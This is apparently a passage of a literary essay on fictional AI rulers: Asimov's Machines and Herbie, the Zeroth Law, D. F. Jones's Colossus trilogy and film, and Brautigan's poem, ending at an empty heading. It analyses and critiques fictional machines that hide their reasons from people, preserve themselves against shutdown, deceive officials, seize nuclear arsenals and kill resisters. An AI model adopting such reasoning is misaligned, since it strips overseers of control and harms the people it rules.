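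The study guide Shmoop points out that the Machines have to hurt some individuals slightly in order to help people in general. Calvin says that a Machine can harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an article for computing professionals, Clarke (1993) cites this passage as one of several in which Asimov lets robots weigh people purely by numbers, although the First Law as written doesn't mention trading one person's harm against another's. Comparing numbers doesn't settle what "minimally" means, however. Calvin is satisfied that Vrasayana can still earn a living, but he might not have described the loss of his factory as minimal.

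The wider law also changes the order of a robot's priorities. Ordinarily a robot's own survival comes last, after the First Law and its duty to obey. But Calvin suggests that economic dislocation harms humanity most, and Byerley agrees. When she asks what is most likely to cause it in future, he unwillingly answers that it is the destruction of the Machines. Calvin concludes that their first care is to preserve themselves "for us". By the same reasoning, a Machine could refuse an order to shut down, because obeying would harm humanity.

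Calvin says that the Machines lack personality, and nothing in the story suggests that they enjoy being in charge. But people would normally want to check a ruler's conclusion that they can't do without it, and here the Machines are the only available source for a forecast of life without them.

She also says that only the Machines know what the ultimate good of humanity requires. It might be a farming society with fewer people and less culture, or complete urbanisation, or a rigid caste system, or anarchy. Whatever it is, "they are going there and taking us with them", preferably without saying so, because people prefer what they are used to and would resist. This is a much larger claim than the one about Vrasayana's factory. The errors in steel and mercury are at most evidence that the Machines protect themselves, not that they have chosen a destination for the human race or would choose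 a good one. Hayek's objection about aims would fully apply to the caste system.

### How strong is the case?

Byerley objects twice that Calvin doesn't know any of this. She admits that it is a guess, though one based on a lifetime's experience with robots, and tells him to rely on it. She had been more modest earlier that evening, when she told him that her method of explaining a robot's behaviour by conflicts between the Three Laws was virtually useless for the Machines, which were so specialised that there was little room for such conflicts.

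Calvin's argument by elimination also overlooks the possibility that a Machine with sound circuits and true data could go wrong because nobody gave it something relevant. Two of the officials have described this happening. Mackenzie tells Byerley that it is a great mistake to suppose the Machine knows everything, and gives the example of cotton buyers, whose judgment nobody can put into figures. Ngoma recalls a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because there weren't enough women nearby and no one had thought to give the Machine any data on sex. Silver thought missing data were unlikely to explain the steel error, but neither Byerley nor Calvin considers whether they could explain the problems at the canal or the mines.

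The membership lists prove less than Byerley and Calvin suppose. The Society recruits the heads of large firms, so an investigator might find a member or two on the board of any Northern company, even one that had had no trouble. Byerley never says how many members work at such firms. The five directors at World Steel are stronger evidence, as are Vrasayana and Villafranca, who come from Regions where the Society is presumably rarer. But even a perfect match between members and errors would fit both Byerley's theory that the members caused the trouble and Calvin's that the Machines were targeting them. When she remarks that these men have all done badly, he replies that this is the result of disobeying the Machine.

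One detail in Ching's account does favour Calvin. Byerley thinks Vrasayana failed because he ignored the Machine's advice, but Ching says the Machine never gave him any. If Ching is right, the Machine itself was responsible for the lapse.

It is hard to imagine an observation that would prove Susan Calvin wrong. She could explain a fall in waste by saying that the Machines had finished removing their opponents, and a rise by saying that they had found more. She treats a Machine's refusal to explain as a sign that it is hiding something, but a plain denial would fit her theory equally well. Her most testable prediction is that Byerley will be hampered at every turn if he tries to ban the Society for Humanity, and the story ends before he tries. Even if the ban succeeded, she could say that the Machines had wanted it.

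If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth, though she never mentions this. In that case, the Machine gave him figures that ignored the rain, he built according to them, and when his superiors ran the same data again, it produced the correct answer and let him take the blame. The Machine would have done more than keep quiet, since it would have deceived him and then misled his superiors about what it had told him. It would also have made the side of a canal collapse. Ngoma remembers that nobody died, but a Machine that may harm people only minimally would have had to be very sure of that beforehand.

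Villafranca may have made an ordinary mistake and blamed the Machine, as Ngoma assumes. The officials had no good way to find out. They checked his story by putting his data through the Machine he was accusing.

If Machines do give false answers, Calvin's reading of the steel reply is also less secure. She argues from its exact wording that the Machine did not say it had no explanation or could not find one, and that it simply would not admit any. Such close reading makes sense when a speaker may be evasive but doesn't lie.

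Clarke interprets the errors differently, as artificial stupidity, meaning deliberate mistakes that encourage people to believe that robots are fallible and that humans still have a role. Mackenzie's conversation offers some support for this. He suggests that the dislocations might not occur if more people could ask the right questions, so in his case the errors help to preserve a belief that people matter. But the mistakes would reassure people equally well wherever they fell. If they really do fall on members of the Society, Calvin's account explains why and Clarke's doesn't.

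Her explanation is probably the best one anybody in the story offers. She is also the expert Asimov used to solve earlier puzzles, so readers who have read the book in order will be inclined to believe her. Even so, when Byerley asks how they can take a chance on her being right, she answers "You must," and he has only her confidence to rely on.

### Why people must not know

Byerley asks what harm an explanation could do. Calvin replies that it would show people that the Machines are directing their future for them, which might make them unhappy and hurt their pride. A Machine must not make people unhappy, so Byerley now has to count hurt pride as a harm that robots must prevent.

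Asimov prepared for this in "Liar!", which comes earlier in *I, Robot*. A manufacturing accident produces a robot called Herbie that can read minds. An ordinary robot has little idea what hurts people's feelings, but Herbie can see it, so for him the First Law covers disappointment and humiliation as well as physical injury. He tells people what they want to hear. He assures Peter Bogert, an ambitious mathematician, that the director has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. He tells Calvin, then thirty-eight, that the young colleague she secretly loves returns her feelings, and that the pretty visitor she had noticed was only his cousin. Calvin begins to wear make-up and seems happy. Then the colleague tells her that he is going to marry the visitor.

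Herbie also knows what went wrong in his own manufacture, but he can't tell the mathematicians, because they would lose face if a machine solved the problem for them. Calvin destroys him by repeating that telling them would hurt them and so would keeping the answer from them, until he screams and collapses. The last word of the story is her verdict on him, "Liar!"

Thirty-one years later Calvin describes Machines that also keep the truth from people to protect their pride, and she approves. She never mentions Herbie to Byerley, and it isn't obvious why she has changed her mind. One difference is that Herbie was short-sighted. His lies were bound to come out within days, and they then hurt more than the truth would have. The Machines can plan over decades, and their silence hurts nobody as long as people don't suspect they are hiding anything. The Machines also avoid Herbie's dilemma, since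 people can't resent being denied an explanation they don't know exists. But this kindness depends on people never finding out, and Calvin knows from her experience with Herbie how painful that discovery can be.

The silence is the paternalistic part of the arrangement. Vrasayana loses his factory for everybody else's good, but the Machines withhold their reasons for the good of the people they keep uninformed, and nobody has asked those people whether they would prefer to know. The reasons are not especially difficult to understand. Checking the millions of figures behind an order for steel may be beyond any human, but Calvin explains the policy to Byerley in a few minutes, and he understands it well enough to be appalled.

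The stories in *I, Robot* are Calvin's recollections to a reporter preparing articles for the Interplanetary Press, so her explanation could reach three billion people. If the explanation would harm humanity, she is doing what the Machines were careful to avoid, and they do nothing to stop her. Perhaps an old woman's unproved theory does no harm, since, as she tells Byerley, people can only guess and keep on guessing.

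### How horrible, or how wonderful

Byerley replies that if Calvin is right, then so is the Society for Humanity, and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that mankind never had any, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it didn't understand. No one can stop the Machines now, she says, because they control the economy. "How horrible!" says Byerley. "Perhaps how wonderful!" says Calvin, adding that from now on every conflict is evitable and only the Machines are inevitable.

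Asimov describes that fire in detail at the start. It burns real logs behind quartz, a button lights it and clears the ashes, and wiring carries the crackle into the room. The narrator calls it thoroughly domesticated. The fire could represent the human race as Calvin describes it, alive but safely contained, and its going out would then seem ominous, but it may go out simply because the evening is late.

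The blog *Philosophical Asides*, which worked through *I, Robot* story by story in 2012, treats Calvin's optimism as Asimov's and isn't persuaded by it. It calls the Machines the invisible hand made visible and likens them to the quantitative systems of modern finance, which were also supposed to tame the whims of fortune. It sees no reason to believe that a perfect system is possible, since some elements will always be unpredictable. This is a fair criticism of the story's premise, and Ching's yeast fashions show where trouble might start. But Byerley would be no happier with Machines that predicted perfectly, because he would have even less chance of regaining control.

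Calvin is hardly an impartial judge of whether robots should run the world. In an earlier story she says she likes them considerably better than human beings, and in the book's introduction she calls them a cleaner, better breed.

Byerley is probably a robot himself. In "Evidence", the story just before this one, an opponent accuses him of being a machine, and he clears his name by punching a heckler in public, which the First Law should prevent. Calvin later points out that a robot could strike a man if the man were another robot. She tells the reporter that she thinks Byerley was a robot, and that he had his body atomised so that nobody could prove it. The blog's author wonders whether Byerley has forgotten what he is when he reacts with such horror. If Calvin is right about him, he governs people who don't know that a robot governs them, much as she says the Machines do on a larger scale.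 His horror might be a performance, or he might sincerely think that the Machines have gone too far.

"Evidence" also shows that Calvin held her later view of secrecy many years earlier. She tells Byerley that a robot would make the best possible civil executive, because the Laws would make it incapable of tyranny or corruption. After a decent term it would leave office, even if it were immortal, since people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them.

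The plot gives readers little basis for choosing between the two exclamations. Nobody in the story goes hungry, and the only known harm is to a few people's careers. Unlike the humanoids, the Machines let people keep their knives and footballs. They are also gentler than Byerley, who wanted to purge the Society by law and admitted that it would mean "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties". But his ban would have been public, so its victims would have known who had dismissed them and why, and might have campaigned to change the law. Vrasayana, by contrast, believes that he lost to a competitor.

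### Asimov's second thoughts

Asimov returned to the Machines in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), set more than a century after Calvin's death. Keith Harriman, who holds Silver's old job, explains that the Machines solved the ecological problems threatening human society and then phased themselves out. They reasoned that if they stayed, they would harm mankind by becoming a crutch, so they "condemned themselves by the First Law".

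In the 1950 story the Machines have to preserve themselves because their destruction would harm humanity, but in the later story the same law requires them to shut down because they count human dependence on them as harm. Either conclusion can follow from the law, depending on what the Machines count as harm. The later Machines agree, in effect, with the Society for Humanity, which had said all along that they were destroying human initiative. But according to Harriman, the Machines again made the decision themselves, and he thinks it was wrong because their departure only strengthened people's fear of robots.

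Calvin was wrong that the Machines were inevitable from then on, at least if the stories share one history, but the ending isn't quite happy. In the anthology *The Complete Robot*, Asimov introduces the story as clearly a "Robot-as-Menace story", the type he had once set out to avoid. Harriman's company is trying to make robots acceptable on Earth by teaching them to judge which human beings deserve obedience. This is a real problem, since a robot that obeys everybody must obey children and criminals. But as Clarke reports, two of these robots reason that outward shape shouldn't matter, and each comes to recognise the other as a human being, fitter than the rest. The Laws are still worded the same way, but they no longer clearly put people first.

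Asimov returned to the idea of a law for humanity in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), calling it the Zeroth Law because it ranks above the First. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or to stand by while humanity comes to harm, which is almost exactly the rule that Calvin had attributed to the Machines thirty-five years earlier. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* traces the law's origin within the plot to the dying words of the detective Elijah Baley, as his robot friend Daneel remembers them. Baley compares a single life to one thread in a tapestry and tells Daneel to keep his mind on the whole.

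Calvin had treated the wider law as obvious, but the robots in the 1985 novel find it extremely difficult. When they first consider whether they might modify the Laws themselves, the thought nearly paralyses them and they can't finish the sentence. Clarke also quotes a human roboticist who attacks the new law as soon as a robot has stated it. She argues that one can point to a particular person and see that he is hurt, but humanity is an abstraction whose injuries nobody can see. A robot later replies that it can detect the combined hum of people's minds, which is ingenious but only helps a telepath. The robots also object that the Zeroth Law deals with vague groups and probabilities, whereas the First Law deals with definite individuals.

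The same objections apply to the Machines. Calvin could name Vrasayana and describe what he had lost, but the benefit that was supposed to outweigh his loss was avoiding a war or depression, and nobody could say how likely either had been. Clarke concludes that the revised laws encourage robots to be superior and paternalistic towards people, and he quotes a sour rewording of the First Law from one of the earlier novels: a robot must not hurt a human being unless it can find a way to prove that the hurt is for the person's ultimate good.

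*Robots and Empire* applies the new law to a much greater harm than a few lost jobs. Daneel's companion Giskard, who can read and adjust minds, allows a plan that will slowly make Earth too radioactive to live on, because he expects it to drive people to settle the Galaxy. He cannot be certain that this is for the best, and the uncertainty destroys his brain.

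## Colossus: a computer that ends war and demands obedience

Colossus, the defence computer in D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, takes over the nuclear missiles of two superpowers, announces its rule to the whole world and kills people who try to stop it. Asimov's Machines, by contrast, rule so quietly that they never need a weapon. Jones was an English author, and *Colossus* was his first novel. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* repeats a claim that he was a Royal Navy commander during the Second World War. The 1970 film, directed by Joseph Sargent from a script by James Bridges, keeps most of the plot but changes some of the deaths and the ending.

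### Two computers and a language nobody can read

Charles Forbin, a scientist, has designed Colossus to detect a nuclear attack and respond without human help. In the novel he has doubts about giving a machine so much power, but the President is eager to pass on the responsibility. EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy* recounts how a worried colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, and Forbin replies that non-scientists should have to read it. In the film, the line is that scientists ought to read it. The change moves some of the blame from the politicians who wanted the machine to the people who built it.

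The film's President announces on television that Colossus has been responsible for defending the free world since three o'clock that morning. He praises it for knowing more than any genius and for having no fear, hate or envy, and he promises that it can't act unless there is a threat. Forbin adds that Colossus supplies and protects itself, that no human can touch it, and that it is incapable of creative thought. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta, a blog that goes through the film scene by scene, quotes the President telling a gathering afterwards that Colossus will now "take that buck", a reference to Harry Truman's saying that the buck stopped with him.

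Almost at once Colossus reports the existence of Guardian, a Soviet computer with the same purpose, which the CIA had failed to identify. Colossus asks for a link to it, but the request sounds so much like an order that Forbin suspects a prank by his staff. He refuses and tells Colossus not to ask again. Half an hour later it hasn't, and his team concludes that people are still in charge. This was a poor test, because Colossus had little to lose by waiting. The President soon grants the link anyway, hoping to find out what Guardian can do.

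The two computers start with simple sums, which amuse the people watching, and quickly reach calculus. Someone compares their progress to five years at Caltech in fifteen seconds. The computers go on to mathematics that nobody can follow and then to a language of their own. In the novel they also exchange scientific theories beyond anything people know. The experts can no longer tell what their machines are agreeing on. The mathematics may be beyond human understanding, while the language could simply be a code that nobody has had time to break.

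Both governments fear for their military secrets and cut the link together. In the film, the Americans argue that taking a firm stand will be ten or twenty times harder later if they give way now. Colossus replies that it will take action and fires a missile at a Soviet oil complex, and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. In the novel, the governments submit and the computers destroy both missiles, though the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but its own missile destroys the Siberian town of Sayan-Sibirsk. Sci-fi interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* puts the dead at hundreds of thousands. A news bulletin in the film puts them at up to six thousand, which fits better with Colossus's later mention of thousands.

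In the film, both governments lie to the public about this. Washington blames a faulty missile test and credits Colossus with the interception, and Moscow reports a meteorite.

### Forbin's captivity and the failed sabotage

In the film, Forbin flies to Rome for a secret meeting with Kuprin, who designed Guardian. Colossus finds out, orders Forbin home and threatens to destroy Moscow unless Soviet agents kill Kuprin, whom it no longer needs. In the novel, where his name is Kupri, the agents behead him for "anti-machine activities". Colossus still needs Forbin, so it watches him day and night through cameras and microphones that it has his staff install.

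Forbin gets one unwatched place, his bedroom, by pretending that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress. She carries messages between him and the people planning to resist. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), an essay by an AI researcher at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, quotes the negotiation. Colossus asks how many times a week Forbin requires a woman. He says every night, and Colossus replies that it asked what he requires, not what he wants. It also draws up a daily timetable of meals and exercise for him and tries to correct the way he mixes a martini. This is the closest the film comes to the humanoids' housekeeping. But Colossus has work for Forbin to do, so it may look after his health only to keep him able to work.

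Forbin concludes that his team can't break into the machine, and that its real power lies in the missiles. The two governments therefore plan to replace the triggers with dummies whenever a missile comes in for servicing, which would take three years. Then Colossus orders them to aim the missiles at countries it doesn't yet control. This requires servicing every warhead, so the saboteurs can work much faster. The President is delighted and says that without its weapons, Colossus is "just a souped-up adding machine".

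Meanwhile, some of the programmers try to overload the computer with a doctored test program. Forbin is playing chess with Colossus when it tells him that the attempt has failed and that the men responsible are being shot. It orders their bodies to be left in view for twenty-four hours before cremation.

Colossus has also known about the dummy triggers all along. In the film, it waits until its broadcast to the world, then detonates warheads in both countries. In Jones's harsher version, it sets off a tampered warhead in its American silo, then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. When Forbin asks Colossus to kill him, it refuses and predicts that he will come to respect and even love it.

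### From preventing war to ruling

The President had given Colossus the job of defending one alliance, but in the broadcast it describes its purpose as preventing war. These are different jobs, since a country can defend itself by winning a war. Neither Forbin nor the President ever announces a change of purpose, but it most likely came when Colossus linked with Guardian. Once the two computers act together, neither has an enemy arsenal to defend against, and a war between the superpowers becomes impossible.

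Most of Colossus's later actions follow from its new purpose. Cutting the link would bring the danger back, so Colossus resists it. Other countries could still start a war, so it points missiles at them. The two governments might recover their weapons and resume their quarrel, so it must defeat every attempt to disarm it. All these dangers come from people, and in the broadcast it says, "I will restrain man." Scott, in a short piece for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, identifies this as the main step, arguing that to secure world peace, Colossus must control humanity, the greatest source of war on the planet.

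Each step gives Colossus a reason to take more power, but none establishes that the benefit outweighs the harm. A person who wanted to prevent war would normally want other things too, such as not firing nuclear missiles at towns. The instruction to prevent war doesn't limit the methods Colossus can use, just as the humanoids' order to guard people didn't limit theirs.

According to The Next Reel's podcast page on *Colossus*, the machine is frightening because it doesn't malfunction. This is right if its task was only to prevent war, but it was also supposed to protect the United States and to do nothing unless there was a threat. It blows up American missile sites in the film and destroys Los Angeles in the book.

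The promise to end famine and disease is even further from the original task, though the President made a similar promise first. In the film, he tells the public that the way is open to eliminate war, famine and suffering and reach "the human millennium", but that first there must be peace. Colossus uses the same phrase in its broadcast and offers people the same future, but says the President will not be in charge of it.

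### Why nobody can take the weapons back

Forbin's team spent eleven thousand man-years making Colossus impenetrable. In the film, it sits inside a mountain with its own reactor and a barrier of lethal radiation. This makes military sense, because if Forbin could switch it off, a Soviet agent might learn to do the same, or capture Forbin and force him to do it. An enemy who knew Colossus could be switched off would also have less reason to fear retaliation.

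The USC Institute for Creative Technologies compares Colossus with HAL 9000, the ship's computer that murders crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL was built for space exploration, and an astronaut can shut down its higher functions. Colossus has no such off switch because its builders worried more about other people than about the technology. Sledge made nearly the same mistake with the humanoids.

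Besides being sealed inside a mountain, Colossus treats any attempt to take its missiles as an attack. It could still lose them, since people have to service them, but a government that removed them slowly would risk losing a city before it finished. That government would also have to persuade the other to act at the same time, because Colossus could use the remaining arsenal to punish whichever disarmed first. In the film, a common enemy leads the Americans and Russians to cooperate better than they ever had, but their plan depends on deceiving a machine that is always learning.

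Colossus also plans to replace itself with a larger, stronger computer. It orders one built on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film, and tells the authorities to move the inhabitants out. Crete has half a million inhabitants, and Colossus says that if the humans can't solve the problem of moving them, it can.

### The broadcast

Colossus introduces itself to the world as "the voice of world control". It says it brings peace, which may be "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". Unlike the humanoid that told Underhill he had no choice, Colossus tells people they can choose, but their options are to obey and live or disobey and die.

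Colossus then explains that it was made to prevent war, has done so, and won't permit another. It admits to killing thousands of people to establish control and save millions later. It announces that it knows about the sabotage and has let it continue so that people will learn by experience, and it detonates the warheads while the world listens. It promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and to build more machines under Forbin's supervision to work on the mysteries of the universe.

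Colossus dismisses the objection about freedom before anyone can raise it. "Freedom is an illusion," it says, and people will lose only the emotion of pride. It adds that being dominated by a machine is easier on human pride than being dominated by other humans. This is the most persuasive sentence in the speech, because most of the people listening already live under governments that could have killed them in an afternoon without their consent. That doesn't mean they should accept Colossus, because human rulers die, quarrel and lose elections, while Colossus has arranged to avoid all three.

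Colossus tells the world that people will come to defend it fervently out of self-interest. Later it tells Forbin privately that he will feel respect, awe and love for it. Forbin answers "Never!", and the film ends. The first prediction is more likely to hold, since people who depend on Colossus for food and peace would have reason to fear its collapse even if they hated it. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies accepts respect and awe as plausible but calls love optimistic.

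Unlike Asimov's Machines, Colossus rules openly. The people who hear the broadcast know who rules them, what it demands and what happens to those who refuse. Because they know this, they can resist, so Colossus needs many missiles.

But Colossus is open only about its terms. Nobody outside knows what the two computers said to each other in their private language, and the governments' saboteurs learn that Colossus has been watching them only when their warheads explode.

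### Does Colossus mean well?

Colossus says it has killed thousands to save millions, and this may be true. The film's President had said that the world was on the brink of a disaster too horrible to contemplate. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. Counting only lives, the six thousand deaths at Sayan-Sibirsk would then save more people than they killed, on average, if they reduced the chance of that war by more than 0.006 percentage points. Colossus's takeover of both arsenals might easily have reduced it by more than that.

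Colossus's lack of emotion also counts in its favour. It doesn't kill from anger or envy, and it doesn't seem to enjoy power. At one point it decides that it needn't destroy a city of 1,750,000 people to get its way. Forbin sarcastically calls this reasonable, which is probably the right word, since the decision doesn't involve compassion. Colossus also promises more than its mandate requires, including exploring the mysteries of the universe for people's benefit. A machine that cared only about preventing war would have no obvious need to do that. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta argues that Colossus isn't really a villain, since it was made to serve humanity and tries to do so by saving humanity from itself.

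The argument from numbers works only if the deaths were necessary, and some of them weren't. Colossus knew about the dummy triggers and could have exposed the plot without killing anyone. Instead it chose to wait and use the warheads to teach a lesson. Perhaps the public needed one, since it had heard only about a meteorite and a failed test. But the governments had known the truth about Sayan-Sibirsk from the start and organised the sabotage anyway, so Colossus had little reason to expect that another lesson would stop them.

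Colossus also calls "unburied death" a kind of peace. If its aim is to prevent war, it can do so by making people prosperous or by killing them all. It says it prefers prosperity, but that preference isn't part of its stated purpose, and when the film ends it hasn't yet fed or cured anybody. Colossus has just committed mass murder, and viewers have only its word that the broadcast is a sincere plan and not a bribe.

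Colossus is therefore benevolent in a limited sense at most. It may well mean to do people good, and the peace is real. But the killings and surveillance serve to secure its rule, and they would look much the same if it cared only about keeping control. Readers have to take its kindness on trust, whereas the humanoids show theirs in nearly everything they do, however badly it turns out. Jones did not show what Colossus's rule was like until he published a sequel eight years later.

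### The sequels: the world under Colossus and without it

*The Fall of Colossus* (1974) is set five years later. Its opening, reprinted in BingeBooks' *The Fall of Colossus* (2019), shows that Colossus has kept its main promises. War and famine are over, and the labour and materials that once went into armies now go into rebuilding. Even Cleo, who has married Forbin, secretly loathes the computer and has every reason to think the worst of it. She still trusts it when it says there are no microphones in their home, because although it can be selective or indirect, nobody has ever known it to tell a direct lie.

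The overpopulation promise has turned out differently. Colossus sets a birth rate for each zone of the world, and a zone that exceeds it must surrender an equal number of its old, incurably sick or insane people "for disposal". The narrator remarks drily that this isn't very popular but is bearable for anyone who isn't old, ill or mad. Colossus has also wiped out a few centres of resistance with missiles, and most people approved, with the indignation "of those safely in the fold". The prediction about self-interest has come true, though in a way that does Colossus little credit, since the people who defend it are mostly those it hasn't selected.

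Colossus still doesn't understand emotion, so it experiments on people. EBSCO describes one experiment that tests whether an artist will give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. When Colossus catches Cleo working for the resistance, it sentences her to three months in a research centre on Tahiti, where it re-enacts the Roman legend of the rape of the Sabine women. By this stage it is hard to believe that Colossus means well, because it treats its subjects as experimental material. The research could still have a kind purpose, since a ruler that wanted to make people happy would need to understand their feelings.

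Forbin is Colossus's chief human representative and has largely accepted its rule, which gives some support to the prediction he had rejected. He looks down on the sect that worships Colossus, but he turns against it only after it takes his wife. He and Edward Blake, the resistance leader, feed Colossus a mathematical problem they received by radio from Mars. As Colossus breaks down, it tries to warn Forbin of a danger from space that it had been preparing to meet.

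The warning shows that Colossus had been protecting people from a threat they didn't know existed, which is strong evidence that it took its guardianship seriously. But it had withheld the reason for its actions even from Forbin, its closest human contact, and from Blake, who ran its input. Either man might have acted differently if he had known that the helpful voices on Mars were the enemy. Meanwhile, Blake tries to seize power himself rather than restore people's freedom. He threatens the world's capitals with automated warships, much as Colossus had said people would do to one another.

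In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians come for half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill a quarter of the population, or about a billion people based on the previous book's figure of 4,145,273,646. Blake's group reactivates the original Colossus to stop the Martians, but it decides to let them take the oxygen. It has calculated that the Sun will one day swallow the Earth and leave Mars intact, so humanity will need Mars as a refuge. Like Asimov's Giskard, it accepts a catastrophe for the sake of the distant future.

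Forbin destroys the oxygen collector with old-fashioned battleships and dies in the fighting. Colossus and the Martians then agree on a slower collection that doesn't endanger human life. The purpose that was supposed to justify a billion deaths did not require them. Even before Forbin opened fire, Colossus had begun to suspect that a compromise was possible, so it is less clear that Forbin's defiance saved those people.

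At the end of the trilogy, Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves. Ironsmith said much the same about the humanoids. Both arrangements are weak because the guardian decides when its wards are ready, so they may wait forever. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says the sequels dilute the first book's warning, and this seems right about the Martians. They give Earth an enemy so powerful that it needs a protector, whereas the danger in the 1966 novel came from people, who might conceivably have dealt with it themselves. But the quotas and experiments strengthen the warning, because they show what Colossus does to people when nobody is threatening it.

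### Critics and the last word

Kirkus Reviews (1967) praised Jones's "precision and assurance" and called the novel a case of man "reduced to impotency". According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, Universal thought the film too grim to release until *2001* succeeded. TCM's *The Forbin Project* dates the film's New York opening to 4 May 1970. Critics there liked it, but few people saw it, and the studio withdrew it and released it again in August with *Colossus* back in the title. It was nominated for a Hugo Award the following year.

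Later critics have mostly admired the film but disagreed about whose side to take. The University of Sydney's *Colossus (1970)* (2022), a blog review, gives the one-word verdict "Logical" and says the computer isn't emotional, psychotic or stupid, "unlike its human masters". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* draws the opposite moral, that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender our autonomy to machines. Weidenbaum (2020), in *KLAATU YOU (41)*, writes that the computer decides the best way to protect humankind is to enslave it, and traces the film's influence in the television series *Person of Interest* and *Devs*.

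Frame Rated's *Colossus* credits the film with anticipating the loss of privacy and dependence on technology in a connected world. USC's *Colossus* is more sceptical and finds the film's warning too obvious and implausible to have much effect. It points out that nobody in the film seriously questions handing control to Colossus, and that Forbin largely escapes blame for it. Forbin does rage drunkenly at his creation in one scene, but he never has to answer to anyone for building it.

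Sargent probably wanted audiences to feel the moral the Encyclopedia describes, since Forbin is the hero and the people Colossus kills are his friends, but the plot doesn't prove it. Every act of resistance in the film fails, several get people killed, and nobody shows that the old balance of terror would have lasted. Forbin has the last spoken word, "Never!", but as he says it, copies of his face spread over a shrinking computer chip, so that he seems to be inside the machine he is defying. Jones had already been less sure of him in the novel, where Forbin also cries "Never!" but the last word is "Never?"

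## Brautigan's poem: machines that watch over people and animals

The speaker of Richard Brautigan's "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" is eager for machines to look after everyone. The poem, about a hundred words long, came out in 1967, a year after Jones's novel. The speaker imagines a meadow and then a forest where animals and computers live together in peace, and finally a whole ecology in which people no longer work and machines watch over them.

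### From Caltech to Haight-Ashbury

In January 1967 Brautigan was a thirty-one-year-old San Francisco poet who was not yet famous. He and another poet, Andrew Hoyem, spent ten days that month in a student house at the California Institute of Technology. In *Poets in Transit*, Crawford, an English instructor there, called the start of the visit "a mutual zoo" and wrote that science and the power of technology sometimes awed and discomfited the two men. The student newspaper, California Tech (1967), reported that they met the physicist Richard Feynman but were sorry that almost no faculty came to their readings. On a rainy 24 January, Brautigan wrote a short poem complaining that he was bored, no matter how smart "these guys" were.

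Brautigan may well have written "All Watched Over" during his stay at Caltech, as The Paris Review says, but the evidence is weak. The *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* page of American Dust, an online archive of his work, traces two other poems in the same book to Caltech but gives no date of composition for this one.

The poem was printed by the Communication Company, which the novelist Chester Anderson and Claude Hayward, a newspaper's advertising manager, had started in January 1967 in the apartment they shared. According to American Dust's *A-Z Index*, they bought a stencil duplicator and offered cheap printing to the hippies of San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district. They also printed for the Diggers, a group of activists and street performers who gave away food. *Cranking it out Old School style* (Cushing, 2010) reports that a local writer, Margo Patterson Doss, helped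 pay for the poem. It came out first as a single sheet and then, in April 1967, as the title poem of a stapled booklet. A note in the booklet gives the edition as 1,500 copies, all free, but Hayward later remembered printing only 500. Brautigan let anyone reprint the poems as long as they gave them away.

Some people who wanted to go back to the land also admired the computer, even though computers in 1967 were huge machines that belonged mostly to governments, companies and universities. A few years earlier, student protesters in Berkeley had worn punch cards to object to being treated as data. The historian Fred Turner explains in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) that cybernetics offered the counterculture a picture of the world without bosses. If animals and machines can both keep themselves steady through feedback, perhaps a community can too, with nobody at the top giving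 orders. The promise of leisure also attracted people to computers. American Dust quotes the historian Charles Perry, who says that the vision of a utopia where robots would do all the work was widespread.

The Caltech newspaper's front page about the poets also reports a lecture by John C. Lilly on talking with dolphins, whose sounds researchers had analysed by computer. Lilly spoke a few days after the poets left, so he can't have given Brautigan the idea, but other people in California were evidently thinking about mammals and computers together.

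### From programming to being watched

Each stanza begins "I like to think", which people often say when they suspect they may be wrong, as in "I like to think I'm a good driver". The speaker then adds an aside in brackets. He wants the meadow "the sooner the better!" and the forest "right now, please!", as though someone could deliver it. The last aside is "it has to be!" That could mean that the future he describes is bound to come, or that he couldn't bear it if it didn't. The first meaning is roughly what Susan Calvin believes about the Machines, but the second seems more likely here, because someone who felt certain would have less reason to plead.

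The setting expands too, from a "cybernetic meadow" to a "cybernetic forest" and then a "cybernetic ecology". An ecology is much harder to leave than a meadow or a forest, since people are part of one wherever they go. By the last stanza, there is no obvious place for anyone who wants to live without the machines, though Brautigan probably wasn't thinking about whether people could leave.

In the meadow, mammals and computers live in "mutually programming harmony", so each influences the other. English 738T (2012), a graduate seminar's blog, explains this as feedback and finds the same pattern in the simile that follows, of pure water touching clear sky. Water rises into the air as vapour and returns as liquid, in a loop that neither side controls.

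But two sides can influence each other without having equal power. Wardens in a deer park put out hay where the deer gather, which in turn affects where the deer go. Only the wardens have a plan for the herd, and that plan may include shooting some of the deer. Asimov's Machines and the executives who disobey them also adjust to one another, and if Calvin is right, only the Machines know where this is leading.

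In the first stanza, people and computers program each other "mutually". The last stanza drops that word, and people have things done to them instead. They are "free of our labors", "joined" back to nature and "returned" to the other mammals. Brautigan doesn't say who is responsible until the final line, where the machines do the watching, and the poem mentions no one who watches the machines.

The words "people" and "human" never appear in the poem. People are presumably among the "mammals" of the first stanza, and in the last stanza the other mammals are their "brothers and sisters". This lowers people's status, though in a friendly way. Williamson's humanoids guard people because people are special to them, whereas Brautigan's machines seem to look after people on the same terms as the deer.

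The deer stroll past computers as if they were flowers with "spinning blossoms", which are probably the tape reels on a 1960s computer. The deer are at peace partly because they don't know what a computer is. If people became like the deer in this way too, they wouldn't understand the machines' reasoning and wouldn't mind. Brautigan doesn't say this will happen, and the people in his meadow may understand computers very well, since they help to program them.

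### Questions nobody asks

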